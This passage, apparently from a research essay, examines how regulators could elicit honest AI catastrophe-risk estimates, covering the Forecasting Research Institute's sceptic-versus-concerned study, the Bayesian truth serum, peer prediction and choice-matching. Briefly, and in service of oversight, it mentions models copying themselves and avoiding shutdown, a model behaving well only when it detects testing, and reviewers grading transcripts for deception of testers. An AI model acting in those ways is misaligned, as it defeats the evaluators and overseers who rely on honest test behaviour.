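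Acemoglu and colleagues proved that however well two people think they understand the evidence, some tiny amount of doubt about it is enough to make both nearly certain that their beliefs will end up significantly different. The disagreement lasts if they give enough weight to the possibility that the evidence is very misleading. It fades if that weight drops quickly for more misleading evidence, as it does in a normal distribution. They also found that beliefs can stay close together for a long time before moving apart, so an official can't assume that a narrowing gap will close.

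### What happened when people with no premium at stake compared notes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to the official's procedure in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for the study, which the institute published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

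Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. About four-fifths of the gap in percentage points remained, and the discussion may not have caused even this small change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

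The researchers also looked for near-term questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together. They collected about 250 ideas, asked for quick forecasts on 33 and examined a few in more depth. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy separated the groups even less.

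Sceptics could not have expected to change their minds much. A person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, so someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%.

Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

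Smaller disagreements can combine into a large one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of catastrophe into four components, and the official could ask for each one separately. Suppose two people both think powerful AI is 90% likely, but one gives each of three further steps a 60% chance and the other gives each 10%. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 19% and 0.09%, a gap of more than 200 times, although they are only a factor of six apart on each of those three steps.

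Some of the disagreement was about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But an official who charges a fee for this year's training run cannot average the risk over that whole period.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups also had different worldviews. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. These differences are close to different priors in the theory's sense.

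The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The concerned participants came largely through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The study also took place before several years of rapid progress in AI.

### Later surveys

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across the first three waves, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

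Superforecasters and experts made nearly the same near-term forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Both groups were cautious, since Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

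Experts and superforecasters also gave similar estimates for smaller disasters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would go on to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller events to serve as warnings and prompt protective rules first.

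Views have shifted slowly. The institute asked panellists in 2025 and again nine months later how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

Faster progress may shift them more, but the 2023 study suggests that a gain in capability alone would not persuade many sceptics about extinction.

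In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected it to become an agent with its own drives, such as self-preservation. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

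People who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, an official could reduce the gap by giving respondents more of it to read.

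The evidence for this is weak. The correlations are modest, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three of which warned about the risks of technology, and none had a clear effect on opinions. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, including reading the case for concern, and hardly changed their minds.

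Many scientists in other fields also don't report a clear change of view after working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants in such projects reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### Where motives come in

Some participants in these studies still put the risk below 0.1% after weeks of argument, even though none of them owed a fee that depended on their answers. A developer that reports 0.1% could therefore be sincere, even if it doesn't change its estimate after seeing other people's evidence.

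The procedure can catch some developers that strategically underreport risk. A developer that says beforehand how much a failed test would raise its estimate will have to explain itself if the test fails and the estimate stays the same. A developer that accepts every reassuring result and disputes every worrying one will also stand out, particularly if independent experts with equally low priors accept both kinds. Reviewers with the complete list of tests can also notice missing results.

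But a developer that underreports its estimate can pass all these checks by lying only about its prior. Suppose it believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% but claims 0.1%. It shares all its evidence, and after a test result that is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, it reports 0.5%. Its real estimate is now 56%, but its report is the same as that of an honest developer whose prior was 0.1%.

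## What different starting beliefs do to the Bayesian truth serum

A developer can pass every check in the previous section by lying about its prior. Trout's remedy for lying is the Bayesian truth serum, but it rewards honesty only if respondents agree beforehand about what the others are likely to say. If they disagree, even a sincerely optimistic developer can expect to earn more by lying.

### The scoring rule

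Under Prelec's rule, an answer *k* scores

ln(share who chose *k* ÷ geometric mean of the forecast shares for *k*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so forecasts of 10% and 40% have a geometric mean of 20%. In the first section's example, where 40% said yes against a forecast of 25%, "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or +0.47, and "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A single forecast of 0% would make the geometric mean zero and the score infinite, so the official has to forbid it.

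Each respondent also gets a score for the forecast. For every answer, the official multiplies the actual share by ln(forecast share ÷ actual share), then adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other scores less. The forecast score is a proper scoring rule, because the official can see the actual shares once the survey closes. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) gave the two scores equal weight, which makes respondents' total scores add up to zero.

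### Why honesty pays under a common prior

Suppose the official defines High and Low risk of an AI catastrophe, then asks experts which one they think is right. Every expert believes that the group is either mostly alarmed, in which case 70% think High, or mostly calm, in which case 30% do. Before considering their own opinions, they all think these two possibilities are equally likely.

An expert who believes the answer is Low treats that opinion as a small piece of evidence that most experts are calm. They lower their probability that most experts are alarmed from 50% to 30%, so they forecast that 42% will answer High. An expert who believes the answer is High forecasts 58%.

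If most experts are alarmed, 70% answer High, while the geometric mean of the forecasts for High is about 53%, so High scores +0.28. Low scores −0.43, because 30% choose it and the geometric mean of the forecasts for it is about 46%. If most experts are calm, Low scores +0.28 and High scores −0.43.

The expert who thinks Low believes there is a 70% chance that most experts are calm. Answering Low therefore has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43, or +0.07, while answering High has one of 0.3 × 0.28 − 0.7 × 0.43, or −0.22. The expert does better by answering honestly, and by symmetry so does an expert who thinks High.

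Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite many experiments in which people infer other people's opinions from their own, as the serum requires. In the first, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" thought more of their fellow students would do it than unwilling students did.

The general proof shows that the answer score is a proper scoring rule in disguise. Let *w* be the true state of opinion among the experts. If there are many respondents, and they are honest and share a prior, the share who choose *k* is P(*k* | *w*), and a respondent who holds opinion *j* forecasts P(*k* | *j*). By Bayes' rule, the score of answer *k* then equals

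the average, over all respondents' opinions *j*, of ln P(*w* | *j*, *k*)

plus a term that is the same for every answer. P(*w* | *j*, *k*) is the probability that someone would give to the true state after learning that one respondent thinks *j* and another thinks *k*. Choosing an answer therefore amounts to choosing a posterior about the state of opinion, and the respondent earns the logarithm of the probability that this posterior gave to the truth. Under that rule people expect to earn most by choosing their own posterior, which they do by giving their own opinion.

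### Which beliefs have to be shared

The common prior in this proof is about how opinions are spread among the respondents, not about the danger itself. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on a related method, uses the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine. They have no fact to agree on, but the truth serum works if they agree about how likely each possible split of tastes is.

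In the same way, Huang and Hubinger could have very different priors about extinction and still both do best by answering honestly. They would only need to agree, before considering their own opinions, on how likely it is that most respondents are alarmed.

This protection disappears if the official asks about evidence instead of opinions. Suppose the official asks each developer whether its latest safety test gave a worrying result. Someone who thinks models are probably dangerous will expect more developers to answer yes than an optimist will.

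### How an honest optimist comes to lie

Now suppose that one developer thinks Low but starts out 95% sure that most experts are alarmed. Everyone else still starts at 50%, and the developer knows this. Taking its own opinion into account lowers the developer's confidence only to 89%. The developer therefore expects to score −0.35 for answering Low and +0.21 for answering High, so lying gives it the higher expected score.

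The table compares this case with three others in which everyone starts from the same belief. Each row concerns a respondent whose honest answer is Low.

| This respondent's starting chance that most experts are alarmed | Everyone else's starting chance | Expected score for Low (honest) | Expected score for High (a lie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +0.07 | −0.22 |
| 95% | 95% | +0.03 | −0.06 |
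| 95% | 50% | −0.35 | +0.21 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, respondents are just as sure that most experts are alarmed, but honesty is still their best strategy because the others are equally sure and forecast accordingly. The lone optimist lies because it expects High to be much more common than everyone else forecasts.

The proof also shows this. The formula scores a respondent who answers Low roughly as if they saw a 30% chance that most experts are alarmed, and one who answers High as if they saw a 70% chance. The optimist's actual estimate is 89%, which is closer to 70%.

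In this example, the optimist switches from honesty to lying when their starting belief reaches 70%. Anyone who starts between 30% and 70% does best by being honest, whichever opinion they hold. This range narrows when experts' opinions are less strongly correlated. If the two possibilities were that 55% or 45% of experts think High, an optimist would lie from a starting belief of 55%.

A developer that thinks High but is sure that most experts are calm has the opposite incentive. If it starts out 95% sure that they are calm, it expects a score of +0.21 for answering Low and −0.35 for answering High. This case is more dangerous for the official, because a company alarmed by its own secret tests knows that outsiders have not seen the results, and so has good reason to think that most of them are calm. Trout wants developers in the survey because of what they know privately, but the serum could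 reward this one for hiding it.

Trout's two remedies for developers' conflict of interest do not help here. Raising the serum's payments also raises the reward for the optimist's lie. Suppose a developer whose honest answer is High, and who starts at 50% like everyone else, could save $100 million by answering Low. It expects to score 0.29 points more by answering honestly, so the official would have to pay about $350 million a point to offset the savings from lying. At that rate, the lone optimist would expect to gain about $196 million by falsely answering High.

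Leaving a developer's answer out of its own fee does not remove the reason to lie that the serum itself supplies.

### What happens when opinions are already public

Suppose a newspaper reports that 70% of the experts think High, and everyone believes it. All respondents now forecast 70% High and 30% Low, whatever they think themselves. If the report is right, High scores ln(0.70/0.70) = 0, Low also scores zero, and so do the forecasts, because they are all perfect. Honest answers score no better than dishonest ones, so any small benefit from lying is enough to give respondents a reason to lie.

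Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, state the condition that fails here, which is that people with different private signals must have different expectations about how common at least one of the signals is. The incentive to be honest weakens even before opinion becomes fully public. In the table, honesty is worth 0.29 points when everyone starts at 50% and only 0.09 when everyone starts at 95%.

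Trout's ban on private polls guards against this, but the official cannot stop respondents from reading the news. Respondents can already read in the 2024 survey of AI researchers that over half of them put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Executives' public figures are less useful for predicting a large panel's answers, because they come from a handful of people who were answering different questions. They matter more if the panel is small or if the official scores developers against each other, since anyone who has read that Amodei puts the risk at 10% to 25% can predict his answer without relying on their own opinion.

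Trout's programme would also publish this kind of information, because developers could roughly infer from the scale of fees what respondents said in the last survey. The procedure in the previous section has a similar problem, because respondents read each other's answers before giving their second estimates. An official who wanted to combine that procedure with the serum could use the serum only for the first round.

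Public statements do not always bring forecasts together. Huang thinks executives who warn of disaster have ulterior motives, so he may take their warnings as evidence of a marketing campaign, while others take them as evidence that insiders are afraid. If respondents all interpret the news the same way, the serum's incentive to answer honestly fades, but if they interpret it differently, some may score higher by lying.

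### Classical peer prediction fails more easily

Peer prediction, the older method, depends on a common prior about the thing being judged. Witkowski and Parkes give an example of two buyers of the same product in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*. Both start with a 0.7 probability that the product is good. Each buyer has a good experience (a "high" signal) with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.1 if it is bad.

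A buyer who had a good experience should then think there is a 76% chance that the other buyer did too. A buyer who had a bad experience should think there is a 34% chance that the other buyer had a good one. The official therefore scores a report of "high" as a forecast of 76% and a report of "low" as a forecast of 34%.

Now suppose a buyer has a prior of 5% that the product is good, and then has a good experience. The buyer then thinks there is about a 30% chance that the product is good and a 31% chance that the other buyer also had a good experience. Reporting "high" would commit the buyer to a forecast of 76%, and reporting "low" to one of 34%, which is much closer to 31%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the buyer expects a score of about −1.1 for truthfully reporting "high" and −0.6 for falsely reporting "low".

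With these numbers, any buyer whose prior is below about 19% does better by reporting a good experience as bad, and any buyer whose prior is above about 90% does better by reporting a bad experience as good.

The same calculation applies if the product is an AI model, the question is whether it is dangerous, and the signal is a worrying test result. If the official assumes a prior of 0.7, a reviewer who starts at 0.05 and sees a worrying result earns more by reporting a reassuring one. The official then misses the warning, even though the reviewer wants only to be paid for a good forecast.

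Asking reviewers for the forecast instead of the signal would not solve this. Witkowski and Parkes point out that a forecast of 34% could come from someone with a prior of 70% and a bad experience, or someone with a prior of about 6% and a good one. The official cannot tell which signal the person saw without knowing their prior.

The method's inventors suggested estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular, because past ratings are a reliable guide only if people gave them honestly without being paid to, and then there is no problem to solve. For AI catastrophes, there is no record to use anyway.

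If the official knew each respondent's prior, the method would work again, because the official could calculate each person's payments separately. The next section describes the methods Witkowski and Parkes went on to design for people whose priors are private and different.

### Checking for a common prior

An official who has run the serum can use the responses to test its main assumption, that everyone starts from the same belief about how opinions are spread. If they do, honest respondents who give the same answer should also give the same forecast. In the High and Low example, all honest respondents who answer Low should forecast that 42% of people will answer High, and all those who answer High should forecast 58%.

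Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the theory implies this, and add that the forecasts of like-minded people "vary considerably in practice". Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such methods and found that no study had reported running the test on the Bayesian truth serum, although it is easy to do. Lehmann also notes that respondents in related studies often had very different priors.

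Some of the variation in forecasts comes from carelessness or rounding. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people could forecast only in steps of ten percentage points. The official could separate this noise from real differences by asking many questions. Careless errors should cancel out across questions, while someone who always expects more alarm than similar respondents do probably has a different prior.

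A respondent's answer and forecast together also imply their starting belief. If the lone optimist were honest, it would answer Low and forecast 66% High, and the official could work out that its starting belief was 95%. But the optimist does better by answering High. Its best forecast is still 66%, because the forecast score doesn't depend on the answer. The official would then infer a starting belief of 78%, which makes the developer look less unusual than it is.

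The official could penalise anyone whose forecast is out of line, but the optimist could avoid the penalty by forecasting 58%, like every sincere respondent who answers High. That would lower its forecast score by only about 0.01 points, while the lie gains it 0.56. The test is therefore better at showing that a whole panel lacks a common prior than at finding the individuals who lied as a result.

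As another check, Lehmann suggests calculating what a hypothetical extra respondent would have earned for each answer. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, experts forecast long-term changes in energy prices. An extra expert who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, would have scored well, but one who predicted 26% to 50% would have lost. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the experts did not meet the serum's assumptions, though chance could also produce such a pattern if few experts chose each range.

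### Whether a majority of independent experts repairs the problem

Trout's majority of independent experts is meant to let everyone expect the others to answer honestly. It could reassure someone like Huang, who already doubts what AI executives say.

In the High and Low example, however, the lone optimist knows that the other respondents are all honest. It lies because it has different beliefs about what honest people think. Adding more independent experts does not remove this reason to lie and may even strengthen it, because the optimist may be surer that outside experts are alarmed than that other developers are.

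Independent experts also disagree among themselves. People in the two clusters of opinion that Field found may well have different ideas about what the typical expert thinks. An expert with no stake in the fee would then have the same incentive to lie as a developer.

A large independent majority limits the damage to the overall result. Suppose 90 independent experts answer honestly and 54 of them say High. If ten developers all think Low but answer High, the share of High answers rises from 54% to 64%. That would probably not change the fee much, but the official would have false answers from the developers, who are the respondents with private test results.

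A majority also helps prevent collusion. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that in any scheme of this kind, respondents could agree to swap the labels, so that everyone who thinks High says Low and the reverse, and in some settings earn at least as much as by telling the truth. They consider this unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. A handful of developers could not arrange it if most of the panel refused to join in. The serum also needs many respondents, because the theory assumes that no single answer noticeably changes the share of respondents giving each answer.

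### What the experiments tested

Trout's evidence that the serum works in practice is Weaver and Prelec's 2013 study. In four of its five experiments, people said which names, brands and scientific terms they recognised. The researchers had invented a third of the items, so anyone who claimed to recognise those was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people answered 72 questions. The researchers told some of them that a method recently published in *Science* would be used to score them and reward honesty, and that the top third would receive $25 each. Others had a random one-in-three chance of receiving $25. Within each group, some people also earned ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

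| How the researchers paid people | Invented items that people claimed to recognise |
|---|---|
| Random bonus | 20% |
| Random bonus and ten cents an item | 42% |
| Truth serum | 14% |
| Truth serum and ten cents an item | 14% |

The serum cancelled out the reward for exaggerating, but the researchers had set the payments so that it would. The expected bonus for honesty was $8.33, while people could gain at most about $4 by claiming to recognise everything. In a later experiment with 70 people, those who had signed a solemn oath to be truthful claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, while those paid by the serum claimed to recognise 21%. Both groups earned extra for each item they claimed to recognise.

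The serum did not remove sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of people paid according to the serum said they recognised "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, probably because they were thinking of "interjection". The serum would not correct a founder who is honestly wrong about the risk either.

In the fifth experiment, people voted on a $4 donation to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, 44% supported the donation. When it was hypothetical, 76% did. Among hypothetical voters whom the researchers paid according to the serum, 47% supported it, or 50% if they had practised with the serum first.

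Barrage and Lee had run a similar experiment in 2010 with less success. According to Lehmann, 40% of their participants voted to donate when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Warning people about the bias worked as well as the serum, which affected only women and inexperienced respondents. Weaver and Prelec could not explain the difference between the two experiments, but suggested that the instructions may have contributed.

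Frank and colleagues ran much larger experiments online. Nearly 4,000 people flipped a coin in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. If everyone had been honest, about 50% of the reported flips would have been tails. The control group reported 43% tails, and the group told about the truth-scoring method reported 47%. In a second experiment, about 3,000 people reported dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers. The method again made reports more honest, but showing people their scores as they answered was not significantly better than just telling them that their honesty would affect their pay.

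Most of these experiments therefore tested the effect of telling participants that honesty is rewarded, and provided little evidence on whether the formula rewards it. Frank and colleagues told participants that researchers had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling and information" and did not explain the calculation. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and concludes that it is effective and that researchers have tested it far better than the serum itself.

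The coin experiment could not have tested the formula, because everyone knows that half of honestly reported flips are tails, and one person's flip gives no information about another's. If people were honest, they would all forecast the same share of tails and their scores would be close to zero, as they are when opinions are public.

Several of the experiments paid a bonus to the top third of scorers, which also changes the incentive. Someone trying to finish in the top third may prefer a risky answer to the one with the best expected score.

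Weaver and Prelec's third experiment comes closest to testing the payments themselves. The 27 participants received no explanation and no request to be honest, but they saw what they earned after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter their rate was lower than that of an earlier group on flat pay. But the researchers did not ask them for forecasts, and took the payments from the scores in the previous experiment. The result shows that when honesty is profitable, people can learn this from the payments, but not what they would do if their beliefs about the other respondents made lying look profitable.

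An experiment with classical peer prediction was less encouraging. Lehmann reports that Gao and colleagues had people play a simple game many times and showed them the possible earnings. The players soon settled on false reports that paid more than the truth, while a group on fixed pay was more honest. The game was unusually easy to exploit, but developers that answer the same survey every year would also have time to learn which false reports pay more.

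Lehmann warns that the assurance used in these experiments may be false, because honesty maximises a respondent's expected reward only if the others are honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. It would be false for the lone optimist, who expects to lose by being honest. Volunteers who stood to win $25 had little reason to check the assurance, but a developer with $100 million at stake could hire someone to check it.

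## Elicitation methods that allow different starting beliefs

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules for people who do not share a prior. The best-developed of these can get a sceptical developer to reveal a worrying test result, but not how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is, which the premium depends on. Under other rules, developers do report that probability, but these rules replace the common prior with assumptions that the dispute over AI risk makes harder to defend.

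### Asking before and after a safety test

Witkowski and Parkes designed a method for respondents whose priors are private and different. An official could apply it to a safety test in four steps:

1. The developer says how likely it is that an independent tester will get an alarming result from a test of the same kind.
2. The developer runs its own test.
3. The developer answers the same question again.
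4. The tester reports a result, and the official scores both of the developer's forecasts against it.

The official infers the developer's result from the two forecasts, without ever asking for it. If the second forecast is higher than the first, the result was alarming, and if it is lower, the result was reassuring. This works because an alarming result makes anyone think another tester is more likely to get one too, whatever they believed at the start. Witkowski and Parkes proved that if the others are honest, each respondent does best by being honest too, even without knowing anything about the others' priors.

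Suppose an optimistic developer raises its estimate from 5% to 12%, and a pessimistic one from 60% to 75%. Their estimates are still far apart, but both rose, so the official learns that both developers saw alarming evidence.

Hiding the evidence costs money if the official uses the scoring rule from the cloud outage example in the first section, under which a forecaster loses the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes *p* but reports *y* expects to lose an extra (*p* − *y*)² of the stake compared with reporting *p*. To hide the alarming result, the optimist has to keep the second forecast at or just below 5%, which costs (0.12 − 0.05)², or 0.0049 of the stake. If the stake is $100 million, that is $490,000. The pessimist would lose 0.0225 of the stake, or $2.25 million.

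Developers whose estimates change least in response to the evidence therefore have the least reason to be honest. A developer whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.5% could hide the result at a cost of $1,600.

These sums are small compared with the fees. If hiding the result would save the optimist $100 million, the stake would have to exceed $20 billion for honesty to pay more. The optimist's income from the first forecast alone would then vary by about $18 billion depending on what the tester found, which few developers could afford. The official could instead ignore a developer's report when setting that developer's fee, but that would discard the developer's evidence about the model the fee covers.

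### Conditions the official has to meet

The developer has to give its first answer before it knows the test result. A developer that had already run the test in secret, and already believed 12%, could say 12% the first time and slightly less the second. That would cost it almost nothing, and the official would record a reassuring result. Witkowski and Parkes consider this timing reasonable for hotel bookings, where a website can ask a customer for a forecast before the stay. AI developers test their models throughout training, so the official would have to choose a new test and hand it over only after the first answer. Even then, the method recovers only the evidence that arrives between the two questions.

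The official also needs a tester who reports results honestly. If a trusted public body runs the second test, the official can check its result like any other outcome, and the developer does best by forecasting it honestly whatever other developers do. If the official instead scores developers against each other, honesty is a developer's best strategy only when it expects the others to be honest.

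Both parties have to be looking for the same kind of evidence. Suppose a developer discovers that its model behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. The developer becomes more worried, but also surer that an outside tester will get a reassuring result. Its second forecast therefore falls, and the official wrongly takes this as good news.

Finally, no evidence can change a prior of exactly zero. Witkowski and Parkes require every respondent to give each possibility some chance. A developer that is certain its model is safe will treat any alarming result as a false alarm, so seeing one won't raise its estimate of the chance that the tester gets one too. If Jensen Huang's "0%" is literal, someone with his beliefs would honestly give the same forecast before and after seeing a result. Witkowski and Parkes suggest paying such people as usual but not using their answers to score anyone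 else.

Under these conditions, a regulator could run the method on a well-defined test with two possible results, the most the original method can handle.

### Why the evidence does not give the level of risk

The forecasts of 5% and 12% are about the tester's result. To turn them into a probability that the model is dangerous, the official would need to know how the developer thinks the test works.

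| What the developer believes | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model gives an alarming result | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that a safe model gives an alarming result | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Chance that this model is dangerous, before the test | 1.7% | 13% |
| The same chance after an alarming result | 17% | 54% |

Both developers would say 5% before the test and 12% after it, so you can't tell from their answers that one thinks the model is about eight times as likely to be dangerous as the other does.

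The method therefore recovers evidence, but not the level of risk needed to set a premium. Witkowski and Parkes accept this limitation for product reviews. They say that when priors differ, the reported experiences are the only objective information, so a website can publish the percentage of good ones and let each reader combine it with their own prior. An official could publish the percentage of alarming test results in the same way, but would still have to choose whose prior to combine it with before setting a fee.

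### The version that needs a minimum shift in belief

Forecasting twice is a burden, so Witkowski and Parkes also offer a version in which the second answer is just "alarming" or "reassuring". The official converts it into a forecast by adjusting the first one. If the first forecast was *y*, the official scores the developer as if it had said

(1 − 2*d*)*y* + 2*d* after "alarming", and (1 − 2*d*)*y* after "reassuring"

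where *d* is a number that the official chooses in advance. Setting *d* at 0.05 turns the optimist's 5% into 14.5% or 4.5%. The optimist now believes 12%, which is closer to 14.5%, so it reports the alarming result.

If the official sets *d* at 0.2 instead, the choice is between 43% and 3%. The optimist's 12% is closer to 3%, so it does better by calling the result reassuring. The same setting works for the pessimist, whose 60% becomes 76% or 36%, because 76% is close to its true belief of 75%.

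To be safe, *d* must be no larger than the gap between the forecasts a respondent would give after an alarming result and after a reassuring one. That gap is about seven percentage points for the optimist and about 37 for the pessimist. The official has to know the smallest gap on the panel, which may be very small if the panel includes a firm sceptic. Lowering *d* to suit the sceptic also shrinks the reward for honesty. The original version is better for a handful of companies that can easily give two forecasts.

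### Paying across many similar tasks

Other methods avoid forecasts by paying people for their answers to many questions of the same kind. Suppose two reviewers read hundreds of transcripts from safety tests and judge whether the model tried to deceive the tester in each one. Some transcripts go to both reviewers. The official pays them based on how often they agree on the shared transcripts, minus how often their answers match on transcripts they do not share.

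If each reviewer says "yes" to 20% of transcripts, their answers to unrelated transcripts will match 68% of the time by chance. If they agree on 90% of the shared transcripts, they score 90 − 68 = 22 points. Two reviewers who say "no" to everything always agree on both shared and unrelated transcripts, so they score zero.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed an elicitation method for yes-or-no questions in 2013. Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, extends it to questions with more than two possible answers by rewarding any pair of answers that are positively correlated.

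A reviewer who thinks deception is common earns nothing extra from that belief, because the subtraction removes agreement that comes from the general rate. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, under a related payment rule, respondents do best by answering honestly whatever the others do, even if their priors differ. The rule pays more when the statistical connection between two people's answers is stronger, and distorting one's own answers can never strengthen that connection. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of similar questions.

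These methods need many similar questions, which do not exist for human extinction. A regulator could not use them to elicit estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but it could use them with the reviewers who grade thousands of test transcripts.

The official would have less control over the grading than they might expect, because reviewers see more detail than a yes or no can convey. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens to borderline cases. In its simplest example, each reviewer forms an impression on a numerical scale with an average of zero and earns a fixed sum for agreeing with a colleague. The official asks reviewers to report "high" whenever their impression is above 0.1.

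A reviewer with an impression of 0.11 should say "high" but thinks there is only a 48% chance that the colleague's impression is above 0.1, so "low" pays better. Once borderline reviewers switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and reviewers just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone says "low" to everything, so if "high" meant "dangerous", reviewers would stop reporting danger even though no model had become safer.

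Subtracting chance agreement prevents this collapse. But Frongillo and colleagues found that in many cases only one threshold is then stable, and it depends on the reviewers' information, so the official could not decide how bad a transcript must be to count as alarming. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to use three grades and letting the official group these into two, which produces more stable thresholds in their model.

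Experts may also be tempted to give the popular answer if their pay depends on matching less informed people. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses the example of which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert may say Florida too. Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking experts for both their own answer and what less informed people will say, and paying more for better information. This requires experts to know what the others believe, which is plausible for a developer because it can usually guess what an outside tester will conclude from a shorter look at the model.

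### Choice-matching

Cvitanić, Prelec, Riley and Tereick introduced choice-matching in 2019. It asks respondents one question whose answer nobody can check and another whose answer can be checked later. As Lehmann explains, respondents earn part of their pay for their own accuracy on the checkable question, and part for the accuracy on that question of everyone who gave the same answer to the uncheckable one.

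Suppose the official asks whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 1%, and how likely a warning event is within two years. A warning event is a defined, checkable incident short of catastrophe that is more likely if catastrophe is more likely. Suppose also that people who answer "yes" give the warning event a 40% chance, and those who answer "no" give it 5%.

A developer that believes 40% but says "no" ties part of its pay to a group whose forecasts it thinks are badly wrong. Under the squared-error rule, it expects that group to lose (0.40 − 0.05)², or about 12% of the stake. If half of a $100 million stake depends on the group, the lie costs the developer about $6 million.

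Unlike the before-and-after method, choice-matching asks for the opinion itself, and it uses the disagreement among respondents instead of assuming there is none. It requires each respondent to believe that the people who share their view on the unverifiable question will also make the forecasts closest to their own on the checkable one.

Finding a suitable checkable question is hard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, sceptics and concerned participants were 20 percentage points apart on extinction, but the researchers found few near-term questions that separated them much. If both camps give the same forecast, a developer loses nothing by joining the wrong group. A developer may also hold mixed views, expecting many small incidents but thinking that each will prompt protective rules, so that catastrophe remains unlikely. It would forecast the warning event much as the pessimists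 do, and would earn more by pretending to be one.

Lehmann describes a test that ran into this difficulty. Zawojska and Krawczyk asked Warsaw residents how much they would pay for new solar panels, and used a donation to reforestation as the second question. Choice-matching requires everyone to think that people who value one also value the other, but in a survey only 54% thought so, and 25% thought the opposite. Respondents also said they understood the questions less well with choice-matching than without it.

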